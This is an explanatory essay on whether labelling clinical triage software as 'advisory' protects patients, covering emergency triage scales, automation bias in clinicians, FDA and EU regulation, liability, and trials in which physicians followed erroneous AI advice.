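# Clinical triage tools labelled as advisory: does the label protect patients?

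## What is a triage tool, and what does calling it advisory promise?

Triage is sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Emergency departments triage people when they arrive, and ambulance services and telephone helplines triage them over the phone. Many of these services now use decision support tools, which are software that gives a person a score, an alert or a recommendation about a patient. Makers, regulators and health services usually describe such a tool as advisory, meaning that it informs the decision but a person makes it. The label also implies that the person will notice when the tool is wrong.

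### From arrival to a place in the queue

According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of emergency departments in the United States grade patients on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five acuity levels, from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). A nurse assigns a level by answering four questions in a fixed order. Patients who need an immediate lifesaving intervention are level 1. Those who are in a high-risk situation, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress are level 2. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resource the visit will use, such as laboratory tests, imaging or intravenous fluids. Two or more kinds mean level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. Finally, the nurse checks vital signs and reconsiders the level if an adult has a heart rate above 100, takes more than 20 breaths a minute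 or has an oxygen saturation below 92%.

One of the handbook's cases shows how that second look can change a patient's level. A 28-year-old woman arrives with generalized abdominal pain and says that her last period was eight weeks ago. She doesn't need immediate lifesaving treatment, and suppose the nurse sees nothing high-risk about her. She will need blood tests and probably a scan, which count as two kinds of resource and put her at level 3. The nurse then takes her vital signs and finds a heart rate of 120, 22 breaths a minute and blood pressure of 92/50. These move her to level 2, because she may be bleeding internally from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, one that has implanted outside the womb. A nurse who had suspected this earlier might have assigned level 2 at the second question, since the handbook lists a possible ectopic pregnancy among its high-risk situations.

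When a vital sign crosses a limit, the scale leaves the nurse to judge whether the patient needs a more urgent level. In another of the handbook's cases, a 34-year-old woman with abdominal pain and vomiting stays at level 3 with a heart rate of 102 and otherwise normal vital signs.

The choice between the two levels affects how long the 28-year-old waits. According to ACEP Now (2023), the magazine of the American College of Emergency Physicians, patients at the top two levels see a clinician within minutes, and departments often send those at the bottom to a separate fast stream. People at level 3, who make up 50 to 70 percent of all patients, wait. At level 2 she gets a bed as soon as staff can find one, while at level 3 she sits in the waiting room, possibly bleeding. The Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales tie each level to a maximum wait, but the ESI sets no times, so an ESI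 level determines little more than a patient's place relative to everyone else.

Under-triage means grading a patient as less urgent than the condition warrants, and over-triage means the reverse. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) measured both across 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in northern California. A level 3 patient counted as under-triaged if staff later had to give lifesaving or other critical treatment, and a level 2 or 3 patient counted as over-triaged if the visit used fewer than two kinds of resource. By these definitions, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits and over-triaged 28.9%.

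Few visitors to an emergency department are critically ill, so the 3.3% can be low even if triage misses many of those who are. The sensitivity of triage (the share of truly ill patients whom a tool or person flags) was 66% for critically ill patients, so about a third of them did not get a high-urgency grade. Some of those misses were probably unavoidable, because the comparison uses information from the whole visit that the nurse could not have had when the patient arrived. Over-triage does harm indirectly, because each patient who moves up the queue without need pushes somebody else back.

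### Question trees, risk scores and language models

The ESI is a simple triage tool, a fixed tree of questions. Software versions, such as the NHS Pathways system that health advisers use on England's 111 helpline, show the questions on a screen and work out the result from the answers. Anyone can retrace a tree's path from answers to outcome. Its main weakness is that users may answer wrongly. "Is this a high-risk situation?" is a hard question, and the Emergency Nurses Association puts nurses' accuracy on it at about 43%. The association also says the algorithm assumes a user with enough clinical knowledge to spot instability and foresee deterioration.

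Statistical risk scores replace the written questions with patterns from past records. A developer fits a model to many earlier visits, and the model turns a new patient's age, vital signs and notes into a probability or a level. *ELICITED* (2026), a benchmark for triage conversations, describes one such system, KATE, which predicts the ESI level from the structured fields and free text of the electronic record. (The 43% figure for nurses comes from the same 2021 study that *ELICITED* cites for KATE, which is a reason for slight caution about it.) Such a score can use far more evidence than four questions can, but a nurse with a queue at the desk has no practical way to retrace the calculation.

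The newest tools are language models, which accept ordinary text and can in principle follow a conversation. *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (2026) covers their use for specialist referrals and diagnoses as well as ESI levels, and cites earlier work in which commercial models reached clinically meaningful accuracy on all three. However, much of the evidence on triage comes from completed records, in which a nurse has already entered the relevant facts, whereas at the triage desk those facts emerge a few at a time.

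In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same triage cases twice, once as full records and once as nurse–patient conversations that grew over five steps. They measured agreement with the correct grade on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, penalizing large errors more than small ones. On full records the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.70. Every model did worse on the conversations, and seeing more of the conversation brought no significant improvement. Deleting the opening four turns, in which the patient states the main complaint, shifted the grades, but deleting later turns changed almost nothing. In a further test on 50 conversations, models and clinicians could choose when to commit to a grade. Three expert clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94, and the best model scored 0.295.

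The conversations in that last test were simulated, and stronger models have come out since, so the size of the gap may not hold. The pattern still matters for the 28-year-old. Her complaint, abdominal pain, is one of the most common in emergency medicine. The signs of danger are the date of her last period and her vital signs, which come up later. A model that based its rating on the complaint alone would probably leave her at level 3.

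### How the advice reaches the user

A nurse's screen can show the same prediction in several forms, and the form affects how much effort it takes to disagree. A score appears beside the other information and leaves the nurse to choose a triage grade. An alert interrupts the nurse, and a nurse who is used to alerts may be reassured when none appears. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people defer to a machine most when it advises that a case is normal. In triage, that is the worst time to defer, because a patient wrongly judged normal is under-triaged.

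A pre-filled grade goes further, because the software enters "3" in the box and the nurse agrees by leaving it unchanged. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* summarizes work reporting that over-reliance is particularly marked under time pressure and where an interface encourages users to accept the default without asking for a reason. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a randomized experiment outside medicine in which 2,784 people annotated material with an AI's suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. A triage grade is also, by design, a single answer, which may invite more deference than a list of options. JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* attributes this concern about single answers to the US Food and Drug Administration.

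A triage tool can even give advice without an explicit statement, through the order in which it lists patients. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) had language models compare emergency patients two at a time, and such comparisons can be used to build a ranked list. A nurse who works down that list has no grade to dispute. To disagree, the nurse would have to look, unprompted, for a sicker patient further down.

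### Trusting a tool too much, or too little

Automation bias means giving a tool's output more weight than the other evidence justifies. The term comes from aviation research. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the formal definition, which describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people stop looking for information because the tool has already given an answer.

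It leads to two kinds of error. An error of omission is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when no alert appears for the 28-year-old and the nurse therefore thinks no further about her heart rate. An error of commission is acting on the tool's wrong advice, as when the nurse has level 2 in mind but finds "3" in the box and leaves it there. The two call for different remedies, since the nurse in the second case had already noticed the problem but deferred to the tool.

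*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found that complacency about automation affects experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not cure it, and that it appears when several tasks compete for attention, as they do at a triage desk on a busy night. Tools can still help, because the same readiness to go along with software that does harm when its advice is wrong is useful when its advice is right. In an early experiment with drug-prescribing software, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct support cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%.

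People can also fail in the opposite direction, by ignoring advice that is right. Psychologists measure how far a person moves with the "weight of advice", which Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, set out as

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

where I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. Say a nurse puts a patient's risk at 10%, the tool shows 50%, and the nurse settles on 22%. The weight is 12/40, or 0.3. That happens to be about the average in general studies of advice-taking, although a weight of 0.5 would usually be reasonable when the advice is well-meant and independent of one's own estimate. General practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI's help came in higher, at about 0.54. So there is no single human tendency to correct for. A warning to trust the tool less would reduce errors of commission and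 would also lead some users to throw away good alerts.

### Four conditions behind the label

Writers who worry about AI in triage often recommend using it only alongside professionals who take responsibility, as Petrica, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage*, report. Rosbach and colleagues describe the appeal of decision support in similar terms: the hospital gains accuracy and speed, and ultimate responsibility stays with the medical professional. Responsibility settles who answers for a mistake afterwards. A patient in the waiting room needs somebody to catch the mistake beforehand, and for that four things have to be true:

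1. The user may depart from the tool.
2. The user has the knowledge, time and information to judge it.
3. The user does depart from it when it is wrong.
4. The user follows it when it is right.

Permission is the only one of these that a label can provide, and even that depends on other things. For example, the software may require a written reason for every override (a decision to depart from the tool's advice), or a manager may question nurses who override often.

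The knowledge, time and information available for a triage decision depend on who is making it and what they can perceive. A triage nurse can see that a patient is pale and sweating, while a health adviser on a helpline has only the caller's voice and answers. Time is short nearly everywhere in triage. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) treats software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as failing its test of independent review, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to examine the basis of the advice.

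Only observation can show whether users reject wrong advice and follow right advice. Counting overrides is not enough, because a department where nurses override 5% of the tool's recommendations might be catching most of its errors or discarding some of its best alerts.

### The joint miss rate

A short formula puts the conditions about behavior together. Take only the patients who are truly critically ill. Let s be the tool's sensitivity, c the share of the tool's misses that the user catches, and i the share of its correct alerts that the user dismisses. The joint miss rate, M, is the share of these patients whom the tool and its user miss together:

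M = (1 − s)(1 − c) + s·i

The formula adds up two groups of missed patients. In the first, the tool fails to flag a fraction 1 − s of the patients, and the user fails to catch a fraction 1 − c of those. In the second, the tool correctly flags the remaining fraction s, but the user dismisses the flag for a fraction i of them.

In an invented example, 200 critically ill patients come through a department whose tool has a sensitivity of 0.85. The tool alone would flag 170 of them and miss 30, while the user alone would miss 40.

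| Who decides (invented numbers) | Tool's misses not caught | Correct alerts dismissed | Total missed | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User alone | – | – | 40 | 0.20 |
| Tool alone | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0.15 |
| Both, user judges independently (c = 0.8, i = 0) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.03 |
| Both, user defers (c = 0.3, i = 0) | 21 | 0 | 21 | 0.105 |
| Both, user defers and dismisses 7% of correct alerts (c = 0.3, i = 0.07) | 21 | about 12 | about 33 | about 0.16 |

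The advisory label brings to mind the row with 6 misses. There, the user catches 80% of the 30 ill patients whom the tool missed, the same share as when working alone. If deference to the tool cuts that share to 30%, the pair misses 21 and most of the benefit disappears. If the user also dismisses a small share of the tool's alerts, the pair misses about 33, which is worse than the tool alone but better than the user alone.

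The pair does worse than the tool alone when s·i is larger than (1 − s)·c, that is, when the user dismisses more correct alerts than they catch misses. With c at 0.3, this happens once the user dismisses more than about 5% of correct alerts, or 9 patients out of 170. A user who judged independently, with c at 0.8, could dismiss 14% before the pair did worse than the tool.

Even the figure of 6 is optimistic. It assumes that the patients the tool misses are no harder for a person to spot than any others. Both are likely to miss a patient who looks well and has unremarkable numbers. Some tools may also reproduce human errors. *Can LLMs Rank?*, for instance, takes the triage nurse's ESI grade as the correct answer, and Sax and colleagues measured how often such grades miss critically ill patients. A tool that matched those grades perfectly would miss the same patients as the nurses, and c would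 be close to zero even before anyone deferred to the tool.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. A user who put every arrival at level 2 would have a joint miss rate of zero, but the queue would no longer rank patients by urgency. M therefore has to be read alongside the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. A low positive predictive value can also raise M, because a nurse who has answered many false alarms in a row has some reason to dismiss the next alert, which raises i.

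## What does the advisory label change in law?

In the United States, a company can sometimes keep its tool out of medical device law by presenting it as advisory. This rarely works in the European Union, where software that only informs a medical decision is still a medical device. The label also matters when a patient sues and a court has to decide who pays.

### The exemption for decision support

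Software with a medical purpose normally counts as a device in US law, so the FDA can demand evidence before a company sells it and reports of injuries afterwards. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some decision support tools out of the definition. The statute, as govinfo prints it, exempts a software function only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from sensors such as heart monitors.
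2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, about a patient or in general.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, because the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

The fourth criterion turns the advisory label into a legal test, and calling a tool advisory is not enough to meet it. The FDA recommends that makers identify the tool's inputs, describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and point out missing or unexpected data for each patient. The test concerns what the maker intends, so a tool could meet it even if most nurses never looked at the explanation. The FDA comes closest to checking how people use the tool when it mentions that some developers may need to run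 usability tests.

The exemption also depends on who uses the tool. Registered nurses count as health care professionals because they hold a license. Software for a call handler with no license or certificate would fall outside the exemption, as does software that advises patients directly.

Congress also let health officials remove a tool's exemption and bring it under device law if they find that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. They must do so by formal order, after at least 30 days of public comment. They must consider, among other things, how badly a malfunction could hurt patients and whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the advice.

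### What changed between 2022 and 2026

In September 2022, the FDA published guidance on how it interprets the criteria. It replaced that guidance on January 6, 2026, and issued a corrected version on January 29. The guidance isn't binding, but companies can use it to see which products the agency means to pursue.

| Issue | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single specific recommendation | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails criterion 3, but the FDA will not enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria |
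| A risk score for a disease | Fails criterion 3 | No general rule; the FDA lets some scores off, such as long-term cardiovascular risk |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | Fail criterion 4; many of the examples cite criterion 3 as well |
| Automation bias | Discussed under criterion 3, with single answers as one cause | Discussed under criterion 4, without the point about single answers |
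| Explaining the algorithm | A summary of its logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, in as much detail as suits the user |

In 2022, the FDA expressed concern that single answers encourage users to defer to them. It dropped this concern in 2026 without producing evidence against it, but kept its argument that urgency makes automation bias worse.

Lawyers disagreed about how much the new text changed. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, called the changes "more than minor" and questioned whether the FDA had put innovation ahead of patient safety. Covington saw no fundamental deregulatory shift. In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, Cooley called the update incremental but its treatment of single recommendations a significant departure. Medmarc used the strongest word, "overhauls", in its title, *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical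 Decision Support*, and noted that Senator Bill Cassidy had accused the FDA of straying from the Cures Act in 2022.

Under the FDA's wording, software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third criterion, so Cooley is wrong to write that it can now count as exempt. The FDA has only promised not to enforce the rules against some of this software, and Gonzalez and Newberger note that it can withdraw that promise. The 2022 text already had the limit on time-critical tools under both the third and fourth criteria, so Covington is also wrong to describe the limit as moving from the third to the fourth. Only most of the discussion moved. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) pointed out that a stray reference remained under the third criterion in the version of January 6, and the reissue of January 29 deleted leftover wording of this kind.

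How much has changed therefore depends on how urgent the decision is. Software that recommends a single antibiotic based on symptoms and past prescriptions was a regulated device under the 2022 guidance, but the FDA no longer regulates it. A sepsis alarm is still a regulated device.

Cooley also complains that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article published by an aeronautics institute. That is weak support for a rule with such consequences. There is much more evidence for automation bias itself, including later experiments on clinicians.

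### Where an emergency triage score falls

Suppose software reads the age, complaint and vital signs of the 28-year-old with abdominal pain and enters "3" as her triage grade. The FDA gives no example of a general acuity score, so the score's status must be inferred from the criteria and the nearest examples.

The score probably passes the first two, because the FDA treats routine vital signs from separate encounters as ordinary medical information in its 2026 guidance. If the software analyzed hourly heart rate and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration, it would fail, because the FDA regards those readings as a pattern.

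The third criterion is harder for the maker to meet. It helps that the user is a nurse, but "3" is a single specific output. The maker could reply that only one level is appropriate for each patient and rely on the new enforcement policy. It might also argue that ordering a queue is administration, which Congress exempted separately in a list that includes appointment schedules and admissions. I doubt the administrative argument would succeed for a score that estimates how ill somebody is, and the FDA already treats software as a device when it indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient.

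The fourth criterion probably decides the matter, since the FDA holds that tools for critical, time-sensitive decisions fail it. The agency's examples separate tools by urgency. Software that estimates long-term cardiovascular risk can avoid enforcement, but software that predicts an event within 24 hours cannot. Software that chooses a care pathway for back pain can avoid it if the pain is chronic, but not if the pain follows an injury and may need immediate treatment. A score that helps decide whether a woman with a possible ectopic pregnancy gets a bed now or sits in the waiting room supports an urgent decision. The new policy on single recommendations would not cover the score, because it applies only to tools that meet the other criteria.

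Under the FDA's reading, an emergency triage score is very likely a device, whatever its label. But Covington notes that the agency has never defined "time-critical", and critics object that the statute does not mention time. A company could raise that objection in court, and since 2024 judges no longer defer to an agency's view of an ambiguous statute. Taken literally, the FDA's sentence would also cover a software version of the ESI's four questions, even though any nurse can retrace them.

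The legal status of language models is less settled. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI in medical devices. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency proposes to judge risk by how strongly the software directs the user and what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. Under that scheme, a triage tool could rank as risky even if it only gives information, because the harm from an error is so large. The discussion paper is not guidance, however, and the FDA left open which generative tools count as devices. In November, Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reported that the FDA had received hundreds of comments.

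### Triage software for scans

Software that looks for urgent findings on scans cannot use the exemption, because it analyzes images. Its makers have to go through FDA review. They still describe it as an aid to a human decision, and the regulation partly defines what that means.

The first such product, Viz.ai's Contact, looks for a blockage in a large brain artery, a common cause of stroke, and alerts a specialist. The FDA authorized it after the company showed that it could notify a specialist sooner. The agency also created a new device class for such software. Under the federal rule for that class (reproduced by FindLaw), the software may notify clinicians about a scan but may not remove any scan from the reading queue, and it runs alongside normal care, which remains the default for every patient. The maker must test whether the software produces effective triage, for example by shortening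 the time to review, and must list the situations in which it may fail.

Under these rules, a radiologist still reads the scan when the software misses a patient, though perhaps later than if the software had flagged it. An emergency triage score has no such backup if the nurse adopts it, because the score then sets the patient's place in the only queue.

Even so, the label did not keep users within its limits. In *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter to health care providers, the FDA warned that real-world use suggested some providers did not know what the software was for. It reminded them that an unflagged scan may still show a blockage, and that a product may not cover every artery. Misuse could lead to missed diagnoses, injury or death. The letter is evidence of a problem, but it doesn't show how common the problem is because the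 FDA gave no count of cases.

Six months later the FDA cleared a revised description of the same product, by then called Viz LVO. Innolitics' *Viz LVO ContaCT* (2022) names the two arterial segments the software analyzes and describes it as "notification-only". Clinicians are not to rely on it to make or confirm a diagnosis. The new wording is clearer, but the submission included no clinical data and therefore no evidence that clearer wording changes what users do.

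### The European Union's AI Act

Under the EU's 2017 medical device regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in at least class IIa, so an outside body must assess it. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or death. Advising a clinician is therefore a reason to regulate software in the EU, whereas it can be a reason to exempt it in the United States.

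The AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of rules. Annex III lists patient triage in emergency healthcare as a high-risk use, along with classifying emergency calls and setting priorities for dispatching ambulances. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control data quality, keep logs and design for human oversight.

Article 6 of the EU AI Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, including some that only prepare for a human assessment. This exemption might cover some advisory tools, but it never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling in EU law includes using personal data to evaluate or predict someone's health, so a tool that calculates a score from a patient's record would almost certainly not be exempt. A fixed question tree may fall outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written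 by people.

Article 14 bears most directly on the advisory label. The provider must build the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits and interpret, disregard or override its output. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names, especially where a system gives recommendations. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

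Together, these articles cover whether users may depart from the tool and much of what they need to judge it. They do less to ensure that users actually correct its errors. A nurse can know about automation bias and still leave the "3" in the box, and Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that users must catch. A provider could measure that share as part of its risk management, but it could also try to comply by providing a warning and an override button.

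The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed in 2026 to move the start date to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Emergency triage software can belong to both groups. When it does, the earlier date presumably applies to its duties as a listed use.

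### When a score is itself a decision

Whether a tool only informs a decision also matters under EU data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The obvious way around this is to have a person sign off on the computer's output.

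The EU Court of Justice narrowed that route in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a woman credit after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA kept the weighting secret and argued that it only supplied information, while the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

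The judges gave two reasons for the ruling. First, according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. Second, treating only the lender as the decision-maker would leave a gap in protection, because the agency would not owe the woman an explanation of its method and the lender did not know the method well enough to explain it.

Nothing in this reasoning is specific to credit, but the court has not applied it to a medical score. A place in an emergency queue can affect someone significantly, and European data protection authorities list access to health services among their examples of such effects. The harder question is how strongly the nurse draws on the score. The situation resembles SCHUFA's if nurses leave the pre-filled grade unchanged for nearly every patient, but not if they examine patients and often change it. A hospital's override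 records could therefore become evidence about whether a human made the decision, although a low override rate might also mean that the tool is usually right.

Triage also differs from the SCHUFA case because SCHUFA sent its score to a separate company, whereas a hospital often runs the triage software itself. The question would then be whether the nurse is really involved in the decision, and under the authorities' guidelines a token gesture is not enough. An insurer that relies on another company's score to refuse payment would be closer to the facts of SCHUFA.

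If Article 22 did apply, the hospital would need explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest, because the score uses health data. The hospital would also need safeguards for the patient, such as a way to have a person reconsider the grade. It is unclear how a patient with internal bleeding could use that right from a waiting room.

### Who pays when the advice or the clinician is wrong

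Suppose the software gives the 28-year-old level 3, the nurse accepts it, and her condition becomes critical while she waits. In an American malpractice case, the test is whether the nurse acted as a reasonably careful nurse would have in similar circumstances. The chart shows a heart rate of 120 and low blood pressure, and the tool's documentation describes its output as advice. Both facts help the patient's lawyer, because the nurse had the evidence and no reason to treat the software's rating as final. The hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and may also be at fault for how it chose the tool or trained its staff.

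A claim against the maker is harder. The patient would have to show a defect in the software or an inadequate warning, and American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. For prescription drugs and many devices, a maker can meet its duty to warn by warning the clinician instead of the patient. An advisory label with a good list of limitations helps the maker defend against a claim of inadequate warning, even if no nurse has read it.

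The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, protects makers less. It treats software as a product and does not require the patient to prove negligence. A court must consider reasonably foreseeable use when it judges whether the product is defective, and it is easy to foresee that busy nurses will accept a pre-filled grade. The maker's liability also does not shrink because someone else, such as the nurse, contributed to the harm.

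In the opposite case, the software assigns level 2 and the nurse wrongly lowers it to level 3. The hospital's own records then contain a correct warning that the nurse rejected. The advisory label allowed the nurse to reject it, but that may not help much in front of a jury.

### What mock jurors made of it

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested a radiology version of this situation in an experiment that *NEJM AI* published in 2025. In it, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who was sued after missing a brain bleed or lung cancer. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* describes five randomly assigned conditions, which varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned its error rate. The figures come from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency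 reduces lawsuits*, a post by AZmed, which sells radiology AI software.

When the radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, 72.9% of participants held the radiologist liable, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. For a missed cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. Participants were about as likely to side with a radiologist who had used no AI as with one whose AI had also missed the finding, so agreeing with the AI offered no real protection.

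Telling participants about the AI's error rates changed these judgments. Among those who learned that half of the AI's flags were false (a positive predictive value of 50%), 48.8% found liability for the brain bleed, instead of 72.9%. Among those who learned how often the AI was wrong when it reported nothing, about a third sided with the patient instead of half, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Bernstein suggested to AJMC (2026) that people tend to think AI is more accurate than it is, which would explain why contradicting it looks careless.

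People who read a short case may judge it differently from jurors who hear expert witnesses at a trial, and findings about radiologists may not apply to triage nurses. If real juries behave similarly, though, a clinician who dismisses a correct alert faces a greater legal risk, while one who agrees with a tool that raises no alert gets no added legal protection. Clinicians would then have an incentive to act on every alert, which would lower the joint miss rate but increase over-triage.

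A follow-up study in *Nature Health* (2026) suggests that reading a scan twice protects clinicians better than an advisory label does. Nearly 75% of mock jurors found against a radiologist who had read the scan once with the AI's help, and 53% found against one who had read it twice, although both had reached the same wrong conclusion. Nobody yet knows whether a second reading would help in the same way when the AI has missed the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

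### Does the label put the blame in the right place?

Critics argue that an advisory label lets a company sell a tool on its accuracy while holding the user responsible for its mistakes. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for this arrangement, in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. The Viz LVO label includes a version of it, in which notified clinicians are responsible for viewing the full-quality images and evaluating the patient before they make decisions about care. This is sensible medical advice, but it could also help the company defend itself in a lawsuit.

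One argument for the advisory label is that it puts responsibility on the clinician, who is often the last person able to prevent harm. A nurse can retake a patient's blood pressure or call a doctor, whereas the tool's maker never meets the patient. Clinicians would have less reason to take these steps if they could avoid liability by pointing to the software.

That reply is convincing for some errors but not others. A nurse who can see a heart rate of 120 on the screen can reasonably be expected to question a triage grade of 3. But the nurse cannot discover that the software under-triages a whole group of patients, because that pattern shows up only across thousands of visits, which the maker and the hospital can analyze. The nurse also doesn't decide how many patients arrive per hour or whether the software fills in the grade in advance. A hospital that makes those choices is better placed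 than the nurse to prevent the resulting errors, but a label addressed to the nurse gives the hospital no reason to do so.

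## Do clinicians follow advice that is wrong?

Clinicians often follow wrong advice, even when they are experienced, trained in the limits of AI and free to ignore the tool. Researchers disagree about why. They are also unsure how often this harms patients, because most of the evidence comes from written cases in which researchers planted the errors.

According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2012 systematic review by Goddard and colleagues concluded that heavy reliance on decision support can lead people to adopt its mistakes. In a 2023 *JAMA* trial, Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians recommendations from a systematically biased AI. The clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

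The largest drops in accuracy come from a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard scale for breast imaging. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

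Every reader in that study saw a suggestion on every mammogram, whether they wanted one or not. An advisory label implies that clinicians have more choice than that, so a fairer test would let them decide whether to look at the advice.

### Physicians who were free to ignore ChatGPT

Qazi and colleagues ran such a test in Pakistan between June and August 2025 and published it in *NEJM AI* as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model) alongside conventional resources. Half the physicians, chosen at random, were offered unaltered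 recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes the scoring. For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses, gave the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. A participant who accepted a wrong diagnosis could therefore still earn points for a good alternative or a sensible test.

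| Outcome | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The raw difference is one average subtracted from the other. The adjusted difference comes from a statistical model that accounts for other differences between the groups, which can easily arise by chance with only 22 physicians in each. Since the adjustment widened the gap, the physicians who received the errors probably started with a slight advantage, which hid part of the harm.

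Both figures understate the gap in the cases with errors, because they average over all six cases and the advice was sound in three of them. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the raw gap in the other three would be about 23 points for the reasoning score and 29 for the top diagnosis. Some physicians may also never have seen the errors, because NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

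The physicians were free to leave the advice unopened, or to read it and reject it, which is all that an advisory label offers. They also had relevant training and an average of more than 12 minutes per case, far longer than a triage nurse usually gets. This gave them some of the knowledge and time needed to judge the advice, but they still left many of the tool's errors uncorrected.

The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. It also can't show whether physicians with a flawed ChatGPT do worse than physicians with no AI, because no group worked without it. (A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to make 72 such physicians more careful.) An earlier study of antidepressant choice by Jacobs and colleagues, *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician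 treatment selections*, did include a comparison without advice. On that task, wrong advice was worse than none. Clinicians' average accuracy score was 0.36 with no recommendation, 0.30 with a wrong one and 0.38 with a correct one, though the gain from correct recommendations was not statistically significant.

### Is it the machine, or is it the advice?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to reading the Pakistani trial as evidence of a bias towards machines. They argue that wrong information harms reasoning wherever it comes from. For example, if a paramedic tells the triage nurse that the 28-year-old with abdominal pain probably has a stomach bug, the nurse may think less about an ectopic pregnancy. Both groups in the trial were offered advice from ChatGPT, and only its correctness differed. The result therefore shows that wrong advice did harm, but the trial did not test whether the same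 advice from a colleague would have done as much.

A researcher could separate the two explanations by giving clinicians identical wrong advice, randomly attributed to an AI or a human expert, and comparing their accuracy with that of a group given no advice. A larger drop in accuracy when the advice was attributed to an AI would be evidence of a bias towards machines. Equal drops would suggest a general tendency to follow advice.

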